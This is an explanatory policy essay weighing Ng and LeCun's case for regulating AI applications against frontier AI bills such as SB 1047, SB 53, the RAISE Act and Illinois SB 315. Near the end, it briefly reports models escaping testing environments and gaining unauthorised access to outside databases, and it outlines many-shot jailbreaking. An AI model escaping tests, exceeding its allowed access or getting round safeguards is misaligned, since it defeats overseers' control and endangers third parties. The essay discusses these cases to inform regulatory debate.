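# Should law regulate AI applications or the general-purpose models behind them? The argument against frontier AI bills

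## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

Governments that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer can regulate particular products and acts, such as medical software or faked pornography. They can also put duties on the companies that train the AI models inside those products, before anyone knows what the products will be. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, are among the best-known opponents of duties on model makers. They argue that law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the general technology.

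### From developer to user

A diagnosis assistant in a hospital can be built in layers. A *developer* trains a *general-purpose model*, an AI model that learns from broad data and can then do many different tasks. A medical software company, the *deployer*, adds instructions and access to patient records and sells the result to hospitals. That product is an *application*, which uses the model for a particular purpose. A doctor, the user, types in symptoms and reads the suggestions. LeCun described much the same layers at a September 2023 hearing, whose record the Senate Intelligence Committee published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He expected common platforms at the bottom, with commercial products on top that companies would adapt to government, education or manufacturing.

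The software company can use a *hosted model* by sending each request to the developer's servers. If the model has *open weights*, the company can instead download its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run or alter the model on its own machines.

A *use rule* applies to an application or an act. For example, a regulator might require clinical trials before anyone sells diagnosis software. A *developer rule* applies to whoever trains or releases the model, regardless of what others do with it. It might require tests of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A lab that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both a developer and a deployer.

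A frontier AI bill places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must typically write a safety protocol, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. These duties apply however people later use the model.

Most of the debate so far has been about California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill. According to VentureBeat, it would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had failed to take appropriate safety measures. It would also have required a yearly third-party audit and protected whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but others have followed. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported new California proposals for emergency shutdowns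 and independent monitors of AI labs, along with an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Ng's case against rules on the technology

Ng and LeCun made the argument together before SB 1047 existed. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) credited it to both of them and applied it to the European Union's AI Act. He praised the Act's rules on software for sorting job applications or predicting crime, but objected to its reporting requirements for developers of general-purpose models, including developers who meant to publish their models.

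The fullest version of the argument is the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which Ng wrote in late 2023 for a series of meetings between senators and AI specialists. (It is undated, but Ng calls that autumn's White House executive order on AI recent.) Ng classed a trained model that sits in a data centre for testing as technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application once engineers build it into software with a purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Ng argued that a technology has too many possible uses for anyone to sensibly weigh its benefits against its risks. A regulator can do that for a diagnosis tool, and can say fairly precisely what the tool should and shouldn't do. Ng compared AI to the electric motor, which can drive a blender or steer a weapon, and proposed that governments regulate the blender and the weapon.

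The executive order sorted models by the amount of computation used to train them, which Ng called a flawed measure of risk. A small model, like a large one, can give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control a weapon. But Ng acknowledged that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. So his claim is that size is a poor guide to danger, not that it is irrelevant.

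Ng wanted regulation to make medical devices and self-driving cars safe and to prevent lending software from discriminating. He also wanted requirements to increase with an application's number of users, so that a company whose chatbot serves 100 million people would face stricter rules than a research project with 100 testers. And he wanted the largest platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists the information they need to spot problems. The firms that train the largest models also tend to run the most popular chatbots, so Ng's stricter requirements would apply to many of the companies that frontier AI bills cover. They would not apply to a developer with a very capable model but few users.

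The argument rests on a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Ng illustrated this with a calculation for one route to human extinction within 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system would go rogue and adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems would fail to notice and stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it would gain the means to carry out its goal at less than 1%. Multiplying these upper limits gives one in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, which seems right. The second figure, for instance, leaves little room for the possibility that several leading systems share the same fault.

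Ng was less dismissive of the risk from biological weapons. He thought the laboratory work would stay hard even with an AI's advice, but he wanted agencies to map the steps an attacker would need to take and favoured "reasonable regulations to choke off paths to this outcome". He did not say whether any of those regulations could apply to the AI model itself.

In June 2024 Ng applied the argument to SB 1047, which was then halfway through the legislature. Ng (2024) argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the draft's definition of a "hazardous capability" could make developers liable if somebody used their model to cause harm on the scale of $500 million in damage. He wrote that no developer can ensure this never happens, and that motor makers under a similar rule would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He also argued that *safeguards*, the training, filters and access limits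 meant to stop a model from helping with harm, can be defeated. Further training can remove them from an open-weight model, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round them, work on hosted models too. Ng also adopted the broader claim of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

Ng's essay for TIME, *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), came out on 29 August, just after the state assembly passed the bill. By then lawmakers had dropped the criminal penalties for perjury and exempted developers below certain spending levels from some requirements. Ng called the amended bill less bad but still opposed it. He argued that its requirements were ambiguous, that companies would have to hire many lawyers, and that the cost would discourage people from releasing open models, which academics need for safety research. He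 also liked two measures that target uses of AI: a Senate bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography and the Federal Trade Commission's move against fake product reviews.

In the TIME essay, Ng softened a claim he had made in June, writing that safety depends "much more" on the application than on the technology. If safety depends even somewhat on the technology, a rule for model developers could improve it, and the disagreement is about how much and with what drawbacks.

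### LeCun, Li and the companies

LeCun has drawn a similar distinction since at least 2021. He told the news agency AFP that year that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", as The Star reported in *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he also accused supporters of such rules of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competition. LeCun's distinction differs slightly from Ng's. A finished model that a company publishes for others to build on is still technology in Ng's sense, but its release is hard to call research.

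LeCun was milder before the Senate, where he spoke as Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. He also said that not every model can or should be open, and he did not ask Congress to confine itself to applications. Under questioning, he explained how Meta had prepared its open model Llama 2 before releasing it. The company removed the most toxic material from the training data, had a separate group spend thousands of hours trying to break the model, and then retrained it to fix what they found. LeCun was describing voluntary practice, not a legal duty, but work done on the model itself fits poorly with the idea that safety belongs only to applications.

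At the same Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, Senator John Cornyn asked why the government should regulate AI when it already regulates the sectors that use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered that sector-by-sector rules were a good starting point. But he said large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were in a murky area because it is difficult to compare their risks with those of AI in a nuclear plant, for example.

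LeCun sided fully with Ng against SB 1047. In a July 2024 post, reproduced in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024), he called Ng's argument excellent and predicted that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI. The Nation (2024) quoted him as saying that Meta would be fine but AI start-ups would "just die". The same article disputed the critics' account of the bill and accused some prominent people in technology of misleading the public about it. LeCun's opposition also reflected his view of the risk. When Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, backed the bill in September, LeCun replied, according to VentureBeat, that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do.

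Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whom the press often calls the godmother of AI, reached the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the person who misused the model, though no developer can predict every use. She thought a mandatory "kill switch" would deter programmers from building on open models, since someone might shut down the model they relied on. She also called the cost and computing threshold arbitrary, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but thought the bill would harm universities through the open models their students study, or later, if public funding let universities train larger models. She did not rule out rules for developers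 in principle; she described herself as "not anti-AI governance" and offered to help the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, write something better.

Companies also make versions of this argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained in *Who Regulates AI?* that many state laws would impose paperwork "aimed at how AI models are built, rather than targeting the harmful uses". IBM calls its position "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

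Most of these speakers have money or careers at stake. Ng's author note in TIME lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund, executive chairman of LandingAI and chairman of Coursera. AI Fund invests in start-ups, and those that build applications gain from free models they don't have to train. When LeCun fought SB 1047, he worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. He is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

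Supporters of regulation have interests too. Ng told the Senate that some large companies hype the dangers so that regulation will lock out open competitors. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) pointed out that the large American labs' warnings about danger coincide with growing competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The suspicion is fair, but it fits SB 1047 badly because several major technology companies opposed that bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also opposed it at first, but after amendments judged that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

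### What Ng and LeCun have said since

Ng's argument has hardly changed, but he now supports federal limits on state AI laws. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng (2025) made the same case against New York's RAISE Act, another frontier AI bill, using a hammer as his example instead of a motor. He approved of the final Texas AI law, from which legislators had cut the duties on model providers in favour of rules for specific application areas. He also supported a temporary federal ban on state AI laws. Congress had considered a ten-year ban and dropped it, and Ng suggested that a two-year ban covering only the most problematic proposals might have passed. In March 2026 he backed a White House proposal for *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. States would keep their general consumer protection laws and control over their own use of AI, but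 could not limit AI development. Ng argued that one badly designed state law could hold back development in all fifty states.

LeCun has shifted from arguing about how to regulate AI to arguing about who may have it. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, and LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). He repeated the comparison that month in a keynote at the United Nations in New York. According to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the cyberattack and bioweapon dangers "very widely overstated" and said that limiting access on security grounds was akin to medieval obscurantism. He argued that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, except in coding and mathematics. The coding exception is awkward for his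 case, because worries about AI cyberattacks are based on that skill. LeCun also said that his new company is betting on a different kind of AI, which gives him a commercial reason to think little of the current kind.

Events in 2026 have not changed LeCun's view. Asked in the autumn about recent incidents of AI systems going rogue, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In November he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating dangers to get open models outlawed. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

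### The argument in five premises

Nobody quoted here lays the argument out formally, and they differ over details. A version that most of them could probably accept has five premises:

1. The benefits and harms of AI arise in its applications.
2. A developer cannot foresee or control what others do with a general-purpose model.
3. A model's size, or the computation spent on training it, does not track its danger.
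4. Use rules can deal with the harms.
5. Developer rules damage research and open models.

The conclusion is that law should contain use rules and no developer rules. Premises 1 to 3 give reasons to think that developer rules aim at the wrong target. They don't show that use rules would work, so the conclusion also depends on premise 4, which low estimates of catastrophic risk help support. Courts and regulators can punish a fake review or pull a faulty diagnosis tool off the market, and the damage stays limited. For an engineered pandemic, however, premise 4 holds only if use rules would stop the attack beforehand, or if the attack is so unlikely that the law can ignore it. Ng and LeCun lean towards the second answer. Even if premise 5 is right about the cost of developer rules, that cost has to be weighed against any harm the rules would prevent.

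People in this debate also tend to conflate the claim that developers should not be liable when somebody else misuses their model with the much stronger claim that developers should have no safety duties at all. Premise 2 supports the claim about liability quite directly, since it seems unfair to make a company pay for acts it could neither foresee nor stop. It supports the claim about duties much less, because a developer can run a test or report an incident without controlling anyone.

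Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made a similar point against Ng in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* (2024). He read the bill as asking developers either to warrant that they expected nothing bad to happen or to do their best to reduce the harm. Neither is a promise that no harm will occur. Ng would presumably reply that the duties were too vague or technically infeasible to comply with, as he wrote of SB 1047 in his 2025 letter. That complaint is serious, but it would not count against a clear and feasible duty, which better drafting could in principle produce.

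In the hospital example, the law could free the developer from liability when a doctor misuses the diagnosis assistant, but still require the developer to test the model before release and tell the software company about known faults. The argument rules out those duties too only if premises 1, 4 and 5 are true in fairly strong forms.

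## What do frontier AI bills require of developers?

In a June 2024 letter, Ng likened SB 1047 to a law that makes a motor manufacturer liable when somebody misuses a motor. The draft he was criticizing was harsher than the final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which passed the two houses on 28 and 29 August. The final version made developers liable for carelessness, not for every misuse of their models.

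### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

At first, the bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing power. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations and updated it every year. People disagree about whether computation is a good measure of danger.

The bill also dealt with *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Companies that only built products on a covered model would not have had these duties. In the hospital example, the bill would have applied to the lab that trained the model but not to the medical software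 company.

For most other copies, responsibility stayed with the original developer. The bill called these copies "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. A copy with a smaller amount of fine-tuning was included only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out a copy whose safeguards somebody had trained away for a few thousand dollars. This may have been a drafting mistake, since elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

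The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
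- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that only repeated a chemistry textbook. Harm from other software also did not count if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it.

### What developers had to do

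Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.

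More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything besides training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure people could trace actions by the model back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use.

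After that, the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Incidents included stolen model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Each year a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and let the Attorney General see the rest.

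The shutdown requirement, which Li called a kill switch, was narrower than many critics thought. A developer had to be able to stop training and to switch off every copy of the model that it controlled. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines, so most of Li's worry about open models did not apply. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were using enough computing power to train a covered model, an amount few programmers ever use.

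The bill left the conditions for a shutdown to the developer, which had to describe them in the protocol. The developer also had to take into account that shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Liability for harm or for carelessness?

*Strict liability* makes a defendant pay for harm it caused, even if it took every precaution. American courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. The more common rule is *negligence*, under which the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A cyclist hit by a car, for example, has to show that the driver was careless, perhaps by speeding or looking at a phone.

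SB 1047 was much closer to a negligence standard. The Attorney General could sue over a violation of the act, but a critical harm was not in itself a violation. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how its precautions compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

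Some duties did not depend on how careful a developer was. A developer with no protocol or no auditor would have broken the law whatever its reasons, but a company can control both. The ban on release is harder to classify. It applied if there was an unreasonable risk, and did not mention what the developer knew or could have found out. A court would probably have judged the risk by what was knowable at the time, but the text doesn't settle this, so a developer that tested carefully and still missed a serious danger would have had some reason to worry.

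Only the Attorney General could sue over the safety duties, though employees could go to court over retaliation for whistleblowing. The bill left other laws in place, so victims could still have sued for negligence. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation before anyone got hurt, but could seek civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later ones. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers.

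Ng was therefore wrong to treat the $500 million figure as a trigger for liability. It described the kind of disaster that developers had to guard against. A careless developer could have owed a penalty for a violation that did far less damage, and a developer could have escaped liability for a costlier attack if it had been careful. A comparable law for motors would require manufacturers of the very largest ones to check whether their motors could help somebody cause a catastrophe, and to take reasonable precautions if so. Manufacturers might dislike that law too, but they could comply with it and stay in business.

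### What changed in the summer of 2024

In fairness to Ng, the bill's text changed a great deal after June. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a history of the bill's versions, lists a 5 June version and four later sets of amendments, the last on 22 August. The June drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their model would not have a hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent it from causing harm. In August legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care".

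Ng's complaint that no developer can ensure its model will never be misused has more force against a duty of assurance than a duty of care, because assurance concerns outcomes and care concerns the developer's conduct. But reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee, and the June drafts also punished the breach of a duty rather than the harm itself. Ng overstated the case against those drafts, and his description does not fit the final bill.

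The August amendments also removed the civil penalties for violations that had neither hurt anyone nor posed an imminent threat. They replaced a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. They added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning so that a start-up spending less than that to adapt someone else's model would not legally count as a developer.

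Marcus's reply to Ng also fits the earlier drafts better, because the final bill did not let a developer avoid its duties by vouching for its model. But Marcus was right on the main point, that the bill never required a guarantee.

### A $600 million attack

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a criminal used a hosted model to plan a cyberattack on a regional power grid. The attack caused $600 million of damage. The bill would cover the model because its developer had spent $200 million on the computing power to train it.

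By then the developer should have written its protocol, secured the model, tested whether it could help with such attacks, installed safeguards and hired an auditor. It must report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it.

If the Attorney General sues, the court would first ask whether the attack was a critical harm. A power grid is critical infrastructure, and the damage exceeds $500 million. But the model must also have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it, and the information it provided must not have been available to an ordinary person elsewhere. If the criminal only asked for a general explanation of how power grids work, the case against the developer would be weak.

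Next, the court would ask whether the developer had broken one of its duties. Suppose its testers had tried to get the model to help with attacks on power grids, and the developer had blocked the methods that worked and monitored accounts about as well as its competitors did. If the criminal then got past these safeguards with a trick nobody had seen before, the developer would probably win, even though its model had helped cause $600 million of damage.

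If the testers had warned that the model could plan such an attack, the protocol required a fix, and managers released the model anyway to beat a competitor, that would look like a clear violation. The Attorney General would still have to show that the violation caused damage or posed an imminent threat, for instance because the missing fix would have stopped the criminal. The penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, and the court could add damages. The bill doesn't specify whether those damages would cover the grid company's losses or only the state's.

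Harder cases fall between these two. Reasonable judges could disagree, for example, if the developer ran sensible tests but skipped an expensive kind of monitoring that one competitor used and two did not.

### What remains of the objection

Ng's strongest objection was that the meaning of "reasonable" was uncertain, and the amendments did not resolve this. Courts have long experience deciding what reasonable care means for drivers and doctors, but almost none deciding what it means for developers of frontier models. The bill also did not define "unreasonable risk" or "materially enable". Comparing a developer with its competitors helps only if the competitors have sensible practices, and the first company to reach a new level of capability has no competitors at that level. After a disaster, a court might also easily think of a test that the developer should have run.

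The timetable made this worse. A state agency had until 1 January 2027 to publish audit rules and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. But audits began on 1 January 2026, and violations could bring civil penalties from the same date. Developers could have spent a year under duties the state had not yet explained.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, called the bill a bare minimum in a reply to Li in Fortune in August 2024. He argued that it let developers assess their own risks instead of prescribing how to do it. The bill did let developers choose their tests, but an auditor and perhaps a court would have reviewed their work. The flexibility Bengio praised also creates the uncertainty Ng described. A law that listed exact tests would be clearer, but it would probably go out of date within months.

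The bill also made developers think about what other people might do to their models, which is difficult for anyone who publishes weights.

### The laws that passed

The three states that have since passed frontier AI laws dropped the duty of reasonable care. In California, the first of the three, Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounted. Illinois's SB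 315 became law on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
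| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a disclosure statement | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a disclosure statement |
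| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty per violation | 10% of training computing cost, then 30%; damages extra | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
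| Start date | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The main duty is much the same in all three states. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, addresses the risks it finds, secures unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about a model and reporting serious incidents.

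The states differ mostly in the details. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns by dropping audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. The maximum fine is $1 million, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protections. To operate in New York, large developers must file a statement of who owns them and share the cost of the office that oversees them.

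A few of these duties concern the model itself, requiring the developer to assess its capabilities, decide on safeguards and report the results. Most of the others concern the company's conduct. It must keep to its framework, report incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it must not silence whistleblowers. None of the three laws restricts what a deployer or user may do with a model. The closest they come to regulating use is requiring a developer to state a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

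Ng's liability argument barely applies to these bills. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only the state can sue over a violation, and a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars private suits over violations. In both states, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident seems to face no fine under it.

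The hypothetical attack on the power grid would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in all three laws. It causes less than $1 billion in damage, and the definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human supervision, which excludes an attack where a criminal directs each step. The developer might still owe a fine if it had broken its own framework, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

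Another weakness of relying on a company's own framework is that the laws list the subjects it must cover but don't set a level of safety it must reach. A cautious legal department may therefore advise the company to promise less. Illinois's audits will help catch broken promises but not necessarily weak ones, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

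OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. The companies' support probably means both that the duties are workable and that they demand little more than these companies already do. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on.

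## Is a general-purpose model like an electric motor?

The final SB 1047 did not treat developers the way Ng's imagined law would treat motor makers. But if models resemble motors in the ways that matter, the comparison could still show that even modest duties on developers are a mistake. An argument from analogy starts with a case where the answer seems obvious, in this case that regulating motors is not a good way to prevent bombings. It then infers the same answer for a second case that shares features with the first. This only works if the shared features are the reason for the first answer. Motors and models both run on electricity, for example, but that is no reason to regulate them the same way.

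### What the comparison relies on

Ng mentions four features that motors and models share. Both have a huge number of uses, most of them good. Their makers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them. The specific benefit or harm almost always comes from the product that somebody builds with them. And, as Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

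The first feature shows that we would lose a lot by banning motors or making them feeble, but it doesn't count against a duty that costs manufacturers little. The second is mainly an argument about liability. The other two come closer to showing that the law should leave the manufacturer alone, but I think they depend on a fifth feature that Ng doesn't list, which is that a motor contributes very little to a bomb's danger. The bomb maker still needs explosives, a guidance system and the skill to assemble them, and could get a motor almost anywhere. If a model contributes much more than that to an attack, the obvious answer about motors doesn't apply to the model.

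Ng's essay in TIME also compares model developers to computer manufacturers, who can't guarantee that no criminal will use their machines to hack into a bank, and to pencil manufacturers, who can't guarantee that nobody will use their pencils to write illegal speech. The pencil comparison is weaker because a pencil adds nothing to the content, while a model can compose the whole text. The computer comparison is closer, but a criminal has to write, buy or steal a program before an ordinary computer can attack a bank, whereas a capable model may be able to write that program.

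### Where models differ from motors

Ng told the Senate that motors help with physical work and AI with intellectual work. He hoped that cheap AI would let anyone hire "an army of smart, well-informed staff". But an attacker could hire the same staff and gain the expertise they lack for some attacks.

Ng answered that the laboratory work would still be hard, just as good tips don't make it easy to win an Olympic medal. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be making many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could use AI to make weapons. That warning seems unreliable to me. A weapon could come first because, unlike a drug, it doesn't have to be proven safe and effective through years of trials.

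Researchers can test whether advice is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. If the model makes no difference, Ng is right about that model and that kind of attack, but a large difference would mean the model supplies something that no motor does. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, which is evidence that some people want this kind of help, though not that they got much of it.

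The comparison to an electric motor can fail when a model supplies knowledge, but only if lack of knowledge is the attacker's main obstacle and they couldn't easily get it elsewhere. For someone writing fake product reviews, a model mostly saves time, so the comparison is fairly accurate.

Another difference is that a motor manufacturer loses control of a motor once it ships, while the provider of a hosted model receives every request. The provider can refuse some requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and update the model for everyone at once, which can make some uses much harder. Ng wrote in TIME that an AI provider has no power to determine how people will use its technology, which is true if "determine" means full control. In this respect a provider is more like a bank. People use bank accounts for countless purposes and no bank can stop all money laundering, but American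 law still requires banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions.

Ng would object that jailbreaks get around the provider's controls. He cites many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions so that the model is more likely to answer the next one. But banks also miss many criminals, and they still have duties. The analogy therefore fails for hosted models, because the provider has control over them. It mostly holds for open weights, because a developer has about as much control over a downloaded model as a manufacturer has over a motor it has sold. The main remaining difference is that the developer chose to publish the weights.

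Models also differ from motors in that they can now work as *agents*, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

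Ng could reply that an agent needs tools and passwords, and that connecting a model to them makes it an application. That seems reasonable if a company gives an agent access to its payroll, because a rule about uses could limit that access. It is much less convincing when a model escapes from a test, because there is no product or customer, and only the developer could have prevented the escape. The ability to act over many steps therefore weakens the analogy for ordinary products, and defeats it for a developer's own experiments.

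Finally, a factory has to build each motor, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost effortlessly. One bad decision about a release can therefore have far greater consequences than one bad motor, and nobody can recall the copies. This difference weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it. Pencils are cheap and widespread too, and nobody concludes that pencil makers need safety protocols. Easy copying adds to the danger only if the model already has a dangerous ability.

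### How the law treats motors and other components

American law does in fact regulate motors, along with several other components, though mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with misuse.

| Item | What the law requires of the maker or seller | Purpose | Aimed at misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many industrial electric motors | Meet a minimum energy efficiency | Save electricity | No |
| Aircraft engines | Get the design certified | Prevent failures in flight | No |
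| Engines in mowers, pumps and generators | Meet emission limits before sale | Reduce air pollution | No |
| High-frequency motor drives | Get a licence for many exports | Hinder uranium enrichment for weapons | Yes |
| Hammers | Nothing about what buyers do with them | Not applicable | No; the law punishes the attacker |

The Department of Energy's efficiency standards are the most literal counterexample to Ng. They apply to many common industrial motors, whether the motor will drive a pump or a conveyor belt. They show that a government can regulate a general-purpose component without ruining the industry, but they are the least useful counterexample because they provide little evidence about regulating for safety.

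Aircraft engines are more relevant, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an engine's design separately from the aircraft's. The manufacturer has to show, for example, that a jet engine can cope with sucking in birds and that its casing can contain a broken blade. So a regulator can learn a lot about safety by examining a component. But an aircraft engine has essentially one use, and the regulator knows what conditions to test for. Nobody could list the conditions to test for everything people do with a general-purpose model.

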